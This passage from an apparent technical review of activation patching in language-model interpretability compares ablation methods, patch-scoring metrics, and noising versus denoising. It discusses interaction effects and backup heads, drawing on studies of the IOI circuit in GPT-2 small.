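Miller and colleagues show that which circuit is correct can depend on the test. They use a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known exactly, because the tool Tracr compiled a short program into its weights. At each position in a string, the program outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". For "xaxx", the outputs should be 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4.

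An MLP layer marks every "x" with 1 and every other character with 0. An attention head then averages these marks up to the current position. The head also has a direct edge from the input, but it uses only the position of each character from that edge, to determine where to stop averaging.

To see whether the direct edge belongs to the circuit, replace what it carries while the network reads "xaxx":

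1. Resample ablation: use the values from another string, such as "aaxa". The letters differ, but the positions are still first, second, third and fourth. The marks still come from "xaxx" through the MLP layer, so the outputs stay correct and the edge isn't needed.
2. Zero ablation: the position information disappears, and the head no longer knows which characters to average. If it averaged the whole string every time, it would output 3/4 at every position. The edge is needed.

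Mean ablation would give the same result as resampling if the experimenter averaged each position separately, because the second character is second in every string. A single average over all positions would destroy the information about position.

The right circuit therefore depends on whether working out the positions counts as part of the task. This had already caused confusion in research on automatic circuit discovery. Conmy and colleagues had tested three search algorithms on this network, and all three seemed to make mistakes. The algorithms used resampling or approximations of it, but their results were compared with the circuit needed under zero ablation. Miller and colleagues compared the results with the circuit needed under resampling instead, and adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

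For IOI, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation when researchers want the circuit to include the parts that make the model predict a name next. They recommend mean ablation when researchers take that as given and want to know what determines which name it predicts.

### Comparing replacement values on a benchmark

Mueller and colleagues compared three replacement values on a larger scale in the MIB benchmark. They ranked edges with edge attribution patching, which multiplies the change in activation by the gradient of the score to estimate the effect of replacing what each edge carries. They then built circuits of increasing size, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. For each circuit they measured faithfulness, scaled so that 1 matches the full model and 0 matches a model with every edge ablated. The final score is the area between the faithfulness curve and a constant 1, so 0 is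 perfect, and random circuits score about 0.7.

These are some of the results, by the values used to find the circuits:

| Task and model | Paired prompt | Mean | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| IOI, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| IOI, Gemma 2 2B | 0.06 | 0.25 | – |
| IOI, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.04 | – |
| Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
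| Harder science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.18 | 0.20 | – |

Paired prompts did best in all 11 combinations of task and model. However, Mueller and colleagues also used values from paired prompts to test every circuit, so the circuits found with paired prompts were tested with the same kind of ablation used to find them. They say they expected these circuits to do best for this reason, and because paired prompts isolate the exact distinction that the test measures.

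A search based on averages can choose less useful edges when the test uses swapped tokens. Suppose two IOI sentences contain the same two names and differ only in which one repeats. The value of an edge that carries the names themselves differs from its average over many sentences, so the search may rank that edge highly. But the edge has nearly the same value in both sentences, so including it in the circuit gains little in the test and takes the place of a more useful edge.

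One part of the benchmark avoids this problem by using a network that Mueller and colleagues trained to perform IOI with a circuit they specified in advance. This let them check the ranking of edges against the true circuit without ablating anything. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, paired prompts scored 0.73, averages 0.78 and optimal constants 0.77. The differences are small and come from a single network, but they don't support the idea that paired prompts are better at finding the true edges.

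The benchmark isn't a full test of optimal ablation either. To save computation, Mueller and colleagues learned the constants first and then ranked the edges, while Li and Janson learn the constants and the circuit together. In Li and Janson's own tests on IOI, replacing everything outside circuits of 1,000 edges with optimal constants did 32% less damage than replacing it with values from paired prompts. They also point out that the circuit Wang and colleagues found by hand looks close to the best possible for its size only under optimal ablation. This favours the method if the hand-made circuit is right, but that is less certain because Wang and colleagues themselves found the circuit to be incomplete.

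### When noise or averages are the better choice

Noise makes sense when no replacement lines up with the original tokens. *Stochastic Chameleons* (Cheng, Cao et al., 2025) used it to study how irrelevant text changes a model's answers about facts. For example, Llama 3 8B gives "French" as the original language of the film *A Secret*, but "Japanese" if the prompt first mentions that Honda makes the Honda Civic. The prompts covered 39 kinds of fact, with subjects of many types and lengths, and making swaps for all of them by hand would have taken a lot of work.

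Cheng and colleagues added noise at three standard deviations either to the names in the irrelevant sentence or to the subject of the question. Restoring clean activations suggested that information from the irrelevant sentence reaches the last token from layer 17 onwards. They then checked this without noise by blocking the last token's attention to the irrelevant sentence at layers 17 and 24. In 465 of 1,000 cases where the irrelevant sentence had determined the answer, the model switched to an answer based on the question. This kind of check is worth doing after any noise experiment because it doesn't depend on how the model handles damaged embeddings.

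Averages suit behaviours that have no natural opposite. A swap needs a second prompt that differs from the first in one respect, and Li and Janson argue that such a prompt may be hard or impossible to write for general behaviours. An average needs only a collection of prompts, though researchers must still choose which to include. Optimal constants need the same collection plus training, and Mueller and colleagues found the full method too slow for larger models.

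## How the corrupted prompt's answer enters the score

A patch changes the model's logits for every token in the vocabulary, and researchers have to reduce that change to one number. One option is the logit difference, which is the logit of the original prompt's correct answer minus the logit of a wrong answer. If researchers made the corrupted prompt by swapping tokens, they use that prompt's correct answer as the wrong answer.

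### Three ways to score a patch

Let r be the clean prompt's answer and r′ the corrupted prompt's answer. For patches from the clean run into the corrupted run, Zhang and Nanda compare three scores:

probability effect = P patched(r) − P corrupted(r)

logit difference effect = LD patched − LD corrupted, where LD = logit(r) − logit(r′)

KL effect = D(P clean ‖ P corrupted) − D(P clean ‖ P patched)

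Here D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) · log(P(t) / Q(t)), summed over all tokens t, is the KL divergence. It is zero when P and Q are the same, so the KL effect measures how much closer the patch brings the whole output distribution to the clean one.

Researchers can normalise any of these effects in the same way as the logit difference, dividing it by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs.

Suppose a model can output only "Mary", "John" or "the", and the right answer on the clean prompt is "Mary". The corrupted prompt swaps the roles, so its answer is "John".

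| Run | Logits of Mary, John, the | Logit difference | P(Mary) | KL divergence from clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4, 1, 2 | 3 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 1, 4, 2 | −3 | 0.04 | 2.41 |
| Patched | 2, 3, 2 | −1 | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| Normalised effect | | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

The same patch restores a third of the logit difference and a fifth of the probability, and closes more than half of the gap in KL divergence. It would score zero on accuracy, because the model still answers "John".

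Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when scores disagree. The logits are a nearly linear function of the residual stream, so a component that adds 1 to the "Mary" logit gets about the same score whatever the other components do. Its effect on the probability of "Mary" depends on how high that probability already was. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability from 0.15 to 0.57, or from 0.001 to only 0.007.

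The choice of score affects where factual recall seems to happen. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, five at a time, at every token of the prompt. With swapped tokens, the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the total at its middle tokens when scored by probability, but 1.22 times when scored by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77. The evidence that models recall facts at the subject's last token is therefore much weaker under the logit difference.

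### What the wrong answer decides

The logit difference doesn't change when a patch raises both answers' logits equally. Zhang and Nanda see this as its main advantage. A head that raises the logits of all names equally may be an important part of the model, but it doesn't help choose between Mary and John, so the logit difference doesn't measure its effect.

With a different wrong answer, the same head could get full credit. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the corrupted prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name. The three contrasts below would credit different components:

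| Wrong answer | What can raise the "Mary" side of the score |
|---|---|
| "John", the subject | Distinguishing the indirect object from the subject |
| "Bob", who isn't in the sentence | The above, and copying any name from the sentence |
| "the" | All of the above, and predicting that a name comes next |

Some corruptions don't supply a wrong answer. Adding noise doesn't create a second prompt, so Zhang and Nanda take r′ from the swapped version. A prompt with three unrelated names has no correct completion, so Miller and colleagues use the subject of the clean sentence as the wrong answer.

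Other tasks have many wrong answers. For the sentences about wars, Zhang and Nanda add up the logits of all later years and subtract the logits of all earlier ones. If the war began in 1745, there are 54 later endings and 45 earlier ones, so a head that raises the logit of every two-digit number by 1 adds 9 to the score without helping the model choose a later year over an earlier one. Averaging the logits within each group would avoid this. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) averages in this way, subtracting the mean logit of the other nine levels of stated confidence from the logit of the original level. *Beyond Patching* (2026), which proposes a method for finding circuits, instead subtracts the total probability of the invalid years from that of the valid ones.

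For answers of several tokens, *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens in each answer, each given the ones before it, and subtracts one total from the other. This would also work for the sums with answers 91 and 90 in models that split numbers into digits, because the shared "9" cancels out and the second digit separates the answers.

The logit difference can rise because the right answer's logit went up or because the wrong answer's logit went down. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability, so a patch that only damages the model can lower that probability and look like a recovery. In the example with three tokens, a patch that lowers the logit of "John" from 4 to 2 and leaves "Mary" at 1 would also score 0.33. The probability of "Mary" would rise too, from 0.04 to 0.16, because probabilities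 have to add up to 1.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports the log probability of each answer alongside the logit difference, each normalised separately. This helps, but the log probability of the right answer also rises when the logits of other tokens fall. Only the raw logit of "Mary" would show that the patch had left it unchanged.

### A patch that leads to neither prompt's answer

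Even when both prompts have clear answers, those answers can be the wrong pair to compare. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) studies how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picks the larger of two numbers. In one pair of prompts, the clean prompt asks for the maximum of 99 and 61. The corrupted prompt replaces 99 with 12, so its answer is 61.

When the researchers patched one direction of the clean residual stream at the first number, the model answered 12, which is correct for neither prompt. The patch made the model treat the first number as the larger one, which changed the position the model took its answer from but not the value at that position.

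The usual logit difference would compare 99 with 61. It would miss the rise in the logit of 12, and it might still increase because the logit of 61 falls. A researcher could then conclude that the patch had partly restored the answer 99. Hindupur and colleagues instead compare 12 with 61. They point out that a patch that only reinserts the value 99 can't raise the score for 12.

This choice makes the normalised score harder to interpret. Since 12 isn't the answer to the clean prompt either, the clean run no longer represents full success, and its logit difference between 12 and 61 can be negative. Hindupur and colleagues still divide by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, which averages 10 to 13 logits, but only to get a rough common scale, so a value of 1 has no special meaning.

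They also score only the first digit, because Qwen splits numbers into digits, and they chose numbers with different first digits so that one token identifies the answer. This scoring hides some odd results. For the clean pair 55 and 70 and the corrupted pair 55 and 33, patching the whole residual stream at the second number made the model answer 30, a mixture of 33 and 70, which counts as a success because of its first digit. For patches along single directions, scoring the whole number gave very similar accuracy.

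### Why probability hides heads that hurt performance

On a clean prompt, the negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10 lower the logit of "Mary", so copying their clean outputs into the corrupted run should make "Mary" less likely. But the swap that changes the second "John" already reduces the average probability of the original answer to 0.03, so no patch can lower it by more than 0.03.

Zhang and Nanda's threshold for negative heads was two standard deviations below the mean effect. The mean was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, so a head had to score −0.027 or lower to pass, and the lowest possible score was about −0.03. Head 11.10 removed roughly three quarters of the right answer's remaining probability, but it scored −0.022 and went undetected. Head 10.7 passed, so it must have removed nearly all of it. Corrupting with noise leaves the right answer with a probability of 0.13, so negative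 heads can score lower, and both heads passed.

Three-name corruption makes the problem worse because the probability of the original answer falls to 0.0005, and scoring by probability misses both negative heads. Scoring by logit difference still detects them, because a logit has no lower bound and can fall by 2 from any starting value.

KL divergence has no floor of this kind either, since it grows without limit as the probability of "Mary" approaches zero. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first subject and the indirect object, only the logit difference found the two negative heads. Both KL divergence and probability missed them. A floor can't explain why KL divergence missed them, but strong effects from the name movers may have raised the threshold.

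Negative heads also complicate the scoring of whole circuits. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a circuit with only half of the helpful components can seem to recover all of the model's performance if it leaves out the harmful ones. Mueller and colleagues therefore report the area under the faithfulness curve as well as the area between the curve and 1. The first is higher for circuits that outperform the full model, so it suits a search for components that help with the task. The second counts a faithfulness of 1.3 as an error, so it suits an attempt to explain everything the model does.

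### Dividing by a small difference

The clean and corrupted scores can be too close for normalising to work even when the model hasn't recovered from the corruption. Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, which studied models that score how likely two passages are to have the same author. Their clean input was a passage by the same author as a reference text, and their corrupted input was a passage by someone else. Some models gave the two passages similar scores, so normalising turned tiny changes after a patch into enormous percentages.

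For their main results, Kulumba and colleagues counted how often the patched model still ranked the right passage above the wrong one. This measure can't exceed 100%, but it gives the same score to a patch that nearly changes the ranking and one that does nothing.

Dividing by a small probability can also inflate a score. Zhang and Nanda tested a score from earlier work on arithmetic that divides the gain in the correct answer's probability by that probability in the corrupted run. When the corrupted prompt contains different numbers, that probability is usually tiny, and the score showed an extremely sharp peak in GPT-J's MLP layers. Much of the sharpness comes from the division, because a rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 counts as a gain of 900%, while an equal rise from 0.1 to 0.1009 counts as 0.9%.

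The order of averaging matters for the same reason. The figure of 87% for the IOI circuit's faithfulness comes from averaging the logit differences over all prompts and then dividing:

average first = mean(LD circuit) / mean(LD model)

divide first = mean(LD circuit / LD model)

Miller and colleagues tried both on the same circuit, and dividing first gave substantially higher percentages. A few single prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Three invented prompts are enough to show how this happens:

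| Prompt | Full model's LD | Circuit's LD | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 1,000% |
| Average first | 2.7 | 2.33 | 86% |
| Divide first | | | 383% |

Averaging before dividing weights each prompt's ratio by the full model's logit difference, so the third prompt hardly counts. This makes the score more stable, but the score can also stay nearly the same when a circuit behaves quite unlike the model on prompts where the model is unsure. If the ratios are averaged instead, one such prompt can determine the result.

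Averaging first is safe only if the average in the denominator is clearly different from zero. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) checks this by randomly resampling its prompts many times and recalculating the denominator, which was positive every time. Hindupur and colleagues divide first, which is less risky because their denominators average at least 10 logits.

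Papers also differ in what they count as zero. In the formulas above, 0% means that the circuit has no preference between the two names. Mueller and colleagues subtract the score of a model with everything ablated:

faithfulness = (LD circuit − LD ablated) / (LD model − LD ablated)

If the replacement values are averages over three-name sentences, the ablated model should give the original names almost equal logits, so the two definitions roughly agree. If the values come from a prompt that swaps the names' roles, the ablated model gives the wrong name a higher logit. When the full model's logit difference is 3 and the ablated model's is −3, a circuit with a logit difference of 0 scores 0% on the first definition and 50% on the second.

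## The direction of the patch and the distance between the prompts

The same two prompts can give different results depending on which run receives the patch. Denoising tests whether a component's clean activation is enough to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether the behaviour persists without it. The results differ whenever a component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing.

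### When both components matter, or either is enough

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with an imaginary circuit in which components A and B feed into C, and only C connects to the output. In an AND circuit, C works only if A and B both have clean activations. In an OR circuit, either one is enough.

| Circuit | Denoising A alone | Noising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | No effect, because B is still corrupted | Breaks the behaviour |
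| A OR B | Restores the behaviour | No effect, because B is still clean |

The same holds for B, while patching C has an effect in every case. A researcher who patches one component at a time therefore finds the whole AND circuit by noising but only C by denoising. For the OR circuit, they find only C by noising but the whole circuit by denoising.

"How to use and interpret activation patching" gives the example of a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel", and a neuron makes "Prize" more likely when it receives both the copied "Nobel" and the embedding of "Peace", so the circuit acts as an AND. If the corrupted prompt replaces both words with random ones, noising identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words, while denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the neuron is enough because its clean activation already reflects what the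 earlier layers computed from the clean prompt. More generally, denoising can restore the output by patching only a cross-section of the circuit, while noising shows which parts have to stay intact.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for these structures in GPT-2 small. They searched for circuits by both noising and denoising, and labelled an edge AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising did, and ADDER, meaning that the effects add up, if both did. To check the labels, they removed one or two edges leading into the same component. Removing a second AND edge did little further damage, removing a single OR edge did little damage, and removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. The labelling works only if the two circuits are about the same size, because a larger circuit will contain extra edges whatever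 their type.

Most automated searches use noising, which causes a problem with OR structures. A search that tests edges one by one can remove the first edge of an OR pair without any effect but then has to keep the other, so which edge survives depends on the order of the search. Chen and colleagues ran their searches with 30 random seeds and compared the resulting circuits. With a search method called ACDC, two 1,000-edge IOI circuits from noising alone differed by about 22 more edges, on average, than two from both directions combined. With another method, EdgePruning, they differed by about 90 more.

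Removing the combined circuits from the model also did more damage than removing noising-only circuits of the same size. But when the researchers kept the circuit and corrupted everything else, the two kinds did about equally well. This is expected with an OR structure, since half of it is enough to perform the task. Faithfulness scores therefore can't show that the other half is missing.

### Backup heads

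Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR structures. This structure is why noising makes a name mover look less important than it is. Denoising avoids this problem because the run on the corrupted prompt has no working name mover to back up.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it prompts about facts and measured how much each layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. They also measured how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output from a different prompt. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the layer's own contribution. Without compensation, it should be at least as large, because damage to one layer can also disrupt later ones.

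In their examples, a later attention layer added more to the answer's logit after the ablation than before. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower that logit, also lowered it less. Both changes offset part of the ablation's effect on the logit, but only the first resembles a backup taking over.

Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. Dropout can't be the only cause, because *The Hydra Effect* found compensation in a model trained without it. Compensation also occurs outside narrow tasks. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), researchers ablated single heads of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its ordinary training text. For many of the heads in later layers, the parts of the model that came after the ablated head compensated for its loss.

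The compensation was incomplete there too, and ablating a head still had a small but noticeable effect. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in the Chinchilla model at about 70%. Noising would then still show about 30% of the component's effect, which is often enough to detect the component but not to judge its importance.

### Measuring the interaction

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Sankaran Vaidyanathan and colleagues express the gap between the two directions as an interaction effect. Let a be the clean prompt, a′ the corrupted prompt and M the component. Y(a) is the score on the clean prompt, and Y(a, M(a′)) is the score on the clean prompt when M has the activation it takes on the corrupted one. Denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE) and noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE):

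PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

The interaction effect (INT) is the difference:

INT = NIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

Suppose M and the rest of the model, B, are each a single number that is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Multiplying them gives an AND, and taking the larger one gives an OR:

| Score | Y(a) | Y(a′, M(a)) | Y(a, M(a′)) | Y(a′) | PIE | NIE | INT |
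|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M × B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| max(M, B) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| M + B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The interaction is positive if the component has a larger effect when the rest of the model is running on the clean prompt than on the corrupted one, and negative if the effect is smaller, for instance because another part of the model can do the same job. If the contributions are additive, the direction of the patch makes no difference.

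The names can cause confusion. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first presented in 2001) defines the natural indirect effect with the treatment held at its reference value. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this quantity the pure indirect effect, following a later convention from epidemiology that calls the interaction effect "mediated interaction". When a paper reports a natural indirect effect, readers need to check the formula to see which direction it used.

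In one variant of Pearl's aspirin example, a patient takes aspirin only when treated with the drug, the drug helps only when aspirin is present, and aspirin alone does nothing. Giving the untreated patient aspirin has no effect, so the pure indirect effect through aspirin is 0. Taking aspirin away from the treated patient removes the whole benefit, so the natural indirect effect is 1. The drug without aspirin doesn't help either, so the entire benefit is interaction, and assigning it to the drug or the aspirin alone would be misleading.

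### Why close prompts shrink the interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a limit on the size of the interaction:

|INT| ≤ ‖δM‖ · ‖δB‖ · K

Here δM is how far the component's activation moves between the two prompts. δB is how far everything that bypasses the component moves, which for a head means the incoming residual stream and the other heads in its layer. K is the greatest curvature of the function that maps the residual stream to the score, over the region between the four runs in the formula for INT. If that function is linear there, K is zero and so is the interaction.

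The product M × B shows why close prompts help. If both numbers move only from 0.9 to 1, denoising gives 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and noising gives 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the two directions nearly agree. The difference of 0.01 is the interaction. When the numbers moved from 0 to 1, ten times as far, the interaction was 1, a hundred times as large.

But a small interaction isn't always small compared with the component's effect. If both numbers move from 0 to 0.1, the interaction is again 0.01, while denoising gives 0 and noising gives 0.01. Denoising still shows no effect at all where noising shows one, but that effect is now so small that a researcher might overlook it.

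Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the role of distance in six IOI heads in GPT-2 small. They moved each head's patched activation gradually from its clean value to its corrupted value, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. This is better evidence than a comparison between tasks, because the two prompts and the rest of the model stayed the same.

They also measured the interaction in 129 small networks compiled from programs with Tracr. In 99 of them, it was practically zero for every component and pair of inputs. Tracr stores each variable in separate directions of the residual stream, so most contributions simply add together. A search method can therefore do well on these networks and still have trouble with the interactions in a trained language model.

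### How well the two directions agree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all attention heads by their average effect in each direction and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Task | How the corrupted prompt differs | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
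| IOI | Names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Later year | Last two digits become 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Later year | Last two digits become 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

They conclude that the rankings agree better when the prompts are more alike. The two IOI results in GPT-2 small support this most directly, because only the corruption differs between them. But the number of changed words is a poor guide to the distance between prompts. The agreement and year tasks each change one token, yet their correlations are 0.996 and 0.513.

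Symmetry may explain part of this difference. If either prompt in a pair can serve as the clean one, noising with one choice is the same experiment as denoising with the opposite choice, because in both cases the model runs on the same prompt with an activation patched in from the other. Swapping the clean and corrupted prompts also swaps the correct answer, which flips the sign of the logit difference, so the measured effect is the same too. If a dataset uses every pair both ways round, the average effects of noising and denoising must therefore be equal for every component, however strong the interaction is within each pair.

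Swapping the clean and corrupted prompts in this way also turns an AND into an OR. In the M × B example, noising gives 1 and denoising gives 0 with one choice of clean prompt, and the two values switch with the other choice. The average over both choices is 0.5 for each direction, so the interaction seems to be zero.

Swapping names in IOI is symmetric in this sense, and so is exchanging singular and plural nouns if the dataset has about as many of each. Replacing a year's ending with 01 or using three unrelated names is not symmetric. The correlations of 0.996 and 0.919 may therefore partly reflect the design of the datasets, and they don't prove that the heads act independently. Looking at the interaction in each pair would show whether positive and negative values cancel out in the average.

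### Name movers and induction heads

The disagreement under three-name corruption affects some of the best-known heads in the IOI circuit. The table shows average effects on the logit difference over 1,000 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 small. The ranks in brackets order the 144 heads from most helpful to most harmful.

| Head | Role | Denoising (PIE) | Noising (NIE) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
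| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 (5) | 0.544 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

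Head 9.9 is the most helpful head by denoising, because its clean output already contains "Mary". Noising removes the same output from a run where other heads can compensate, and the measured effect is about a ninth as large. Head 9.6 is the second most helpful head by denoising but the third most harmful by noising.

Part of the compensation comes from heads that work against the name movers. Ablating one of them, head 10.7, normally improves the logit difference by 1.25. When all three name movers had already been ablated, ablating 10.7 made the logit difference 0.27 worse. So removing the name movers also removes the harm that 10.7 usually does.

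Induction head 5.5 shows the opposite pattern, with an effect close to zero by denoising but ranked second by noising. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that no name repeats in the three-name prompt, so heads that detect repeated names have nothing to detect. That can't be the full explanation, because denoising inserts the head's clean output, which already carries the signal from the repeated name. The corrupted prompt probably lacks the names that later heads need to use this signal, as it did for the S-inhibition heads when Zhang and Nanda replaced the first two names. In the clean run, those names are present, so removing the signal does a lot of damage.

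Neither ranking recovers the circuit of 26 heads. The top 26 heads by noising include all nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads but leave out name mover 9.6. The top 26 by denoising include all three name movers but only one of those nine heads (5.5).

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that noising with swapped names instead of three-name corruption would leave all four induction heads, including 5.5, outside the top 26. They take this as a reason to prefer the three-name prompts, which reveal these heads.

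An earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests a more specific explanation. They patched the duplicate token and induction heads together. When the activations came from sentences with a different signal for the repeated name's position, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. It fell less than 8% as much when the activations came from sentences with different names in the same positions. The duplicate token and induction heads evidently carry the position of the repeated name and very little about which name it is. Exchanging the two names everywhere leaves that position unchanged, so δM is close to zero.

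Changing only the second subject name moves the repetition, which is probably why Zhang and Nanda found head 5.5 with that swap, even when denoising. A corrupted prompt that is close to the clean one can therefore reveal an induction head if it changes the information that the head carries.

### Ablating heads in groups

Researchers often rank components by their individual effects and then ablate them together, but the combined damage can differ from the sum of those effects. In an AND circuit, noising either component alone does all the damage, so noising both does less damage than the sum of the two effects. In an OR circuit, noising either one alone does nothing, but noising both breaks the behaviour.

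Vaidyanathan and colleagues found both patterns in the IOI circuit. They tested all 36 pairs that combine an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head. In every pair, ablating both heads together did less damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each alone. This fits an AND, since the S-inhibition heads depend on the signal from the earlier heads.

The backup heads were less uniform. Heads 10.2 and 11.2 behave like backups in an OR structure. Ablating 10.2 normally lowers the logit difference by 0.05, but lowers it by 0.31 when the three name movers are also ablated, and 11.2 changes from harmful to helpful. But heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers, mattered about as much with the name movers ablated as with them intact. All three have negative interaction effects, so a negative value doesn't show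 that a head stands in for a particular group of heads.

Chen and colleagues found that OR structures in this circuit almost always join heads with the same function, and AND structures usually join heads with different ones. The results for 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 show that the reverse doesn't follow, because heads with similar functions don't always replace each other. The two studies aren't directly comparable, though, because Chen and colleagues looked at edges instead of whole heads, and their corrupted prompts changed only the second subject name.

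The same problem occurs with MLP layers when the model has to predict a later year. In GPT-2 small, ablating MLP 1 lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops. Ranking the layers by their individual effects would underestimate how much the model depends on the two together.

The most surprising result is that ablating all 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating all 144 had the smaller effect in 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

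This happens because the effect of the other 118 heads depends on whether the circuit is intact. When it is, ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they help. When the circuit is already ablated, ablating them raises the logit difference by 1.08, so they push the model towards the wrong name. If the model starts with a logit difference of about 3.56, as it did on Wang and colleagues' sentences, ablating every head leaves almost no preference between the names, while ablating only the circuit leaves a preference for the wrong one. The drop in logit difference from ablating a circuit therefore includes the effect of the remaining heads in its absence, and can overstate how much the circuit contributes.

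Measuring every combination isn't practical, because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets of two or more heads, each of which could have its own interaction. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads because they already had an idea of what the name movers did and ablated them as a group.

### Choosing between close and distant prompts

Close prompts make single-component results easier to interpret. Heimersheim and Nanda note that denoising usually finds too little and noising too much, and that a narrow swap reduces both problems. However, a component may then show no effect because the swap leaves its input almost unchanged, or because it matters only in combination with something else that barely changes. Such a component can rank low in both directions, so agreement between them doesn't reveal it.

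Three-name prompts bring out more of these heads, but the resulting ranking depends heavily on the direction. Patching with them also combines activations from less similar prompts, which may put the model in a state that ordinary text never produces. For a distant pair, it seems worth running both directions. This takes only one more sweep over the components, and the difference between the two results gives the interaction effect for each component. Components with a large interaction are good candidates for group ablations. For close pairs, a sweep in the other direction may add little, and it is probably more useful to try another swap that changes a different variable, such as the position of the repeated name instead of the names.

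## When patching creates internal states the model never produces

A patched run mixes activations from two prompts. Even when both prompts are ordinary text, the mixture may be one that no real input produces. Such a state is off-distribution, like the noisy embeddings that Gaussian noise corruption creates. The later layers still compute an output from it, but they may do so differently than usual.

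How unusual the state is depends partly on what the patch replaces. Replacing the whole residual stream at one token inserts a vector the model produced on another prompt, so only its combination with the other tokens' vectors is new. Replacing one attention head's output adds a vector from one prompt to a residual stream from another, and the sum may be unusual. Replacing the values of a few neurons, or the component along one direction, can create an activation vector unlike any the model produces when unpatched.

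Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, describe a small layer whose answer changes when a natural value appears in the wrong context. The layer computes y = h₁ − h₂ + (h₃ + h₄)/2, and its answer is the sign of y. On every ordinary input, h₁ equals h₂, so they cancel.

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ and h₄ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
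| Base | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Base with h₂ from the source | 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 |

The patch reproduces the source's score exactly, so h₂ seems to carry the answer, although h₁ and h₂ together contribute nothing on ordinary inputs. Patching in the other direction doesn't reveal the problem. Putting the base's h₂ into the source run changes y from −1 to 1, because the contributions add without interacting. Two whole attention heads whose outputs always cancelled would behave the same way. Grant and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely in practice.

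### Combining parts of two activations

Suppose a model's activations always fall inside a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. The points (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are both inside, about 0.91 from the centre. A patch that combines the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second point gives (0.9, 0.9), which is outside the disc, about 1.27 from the centre.

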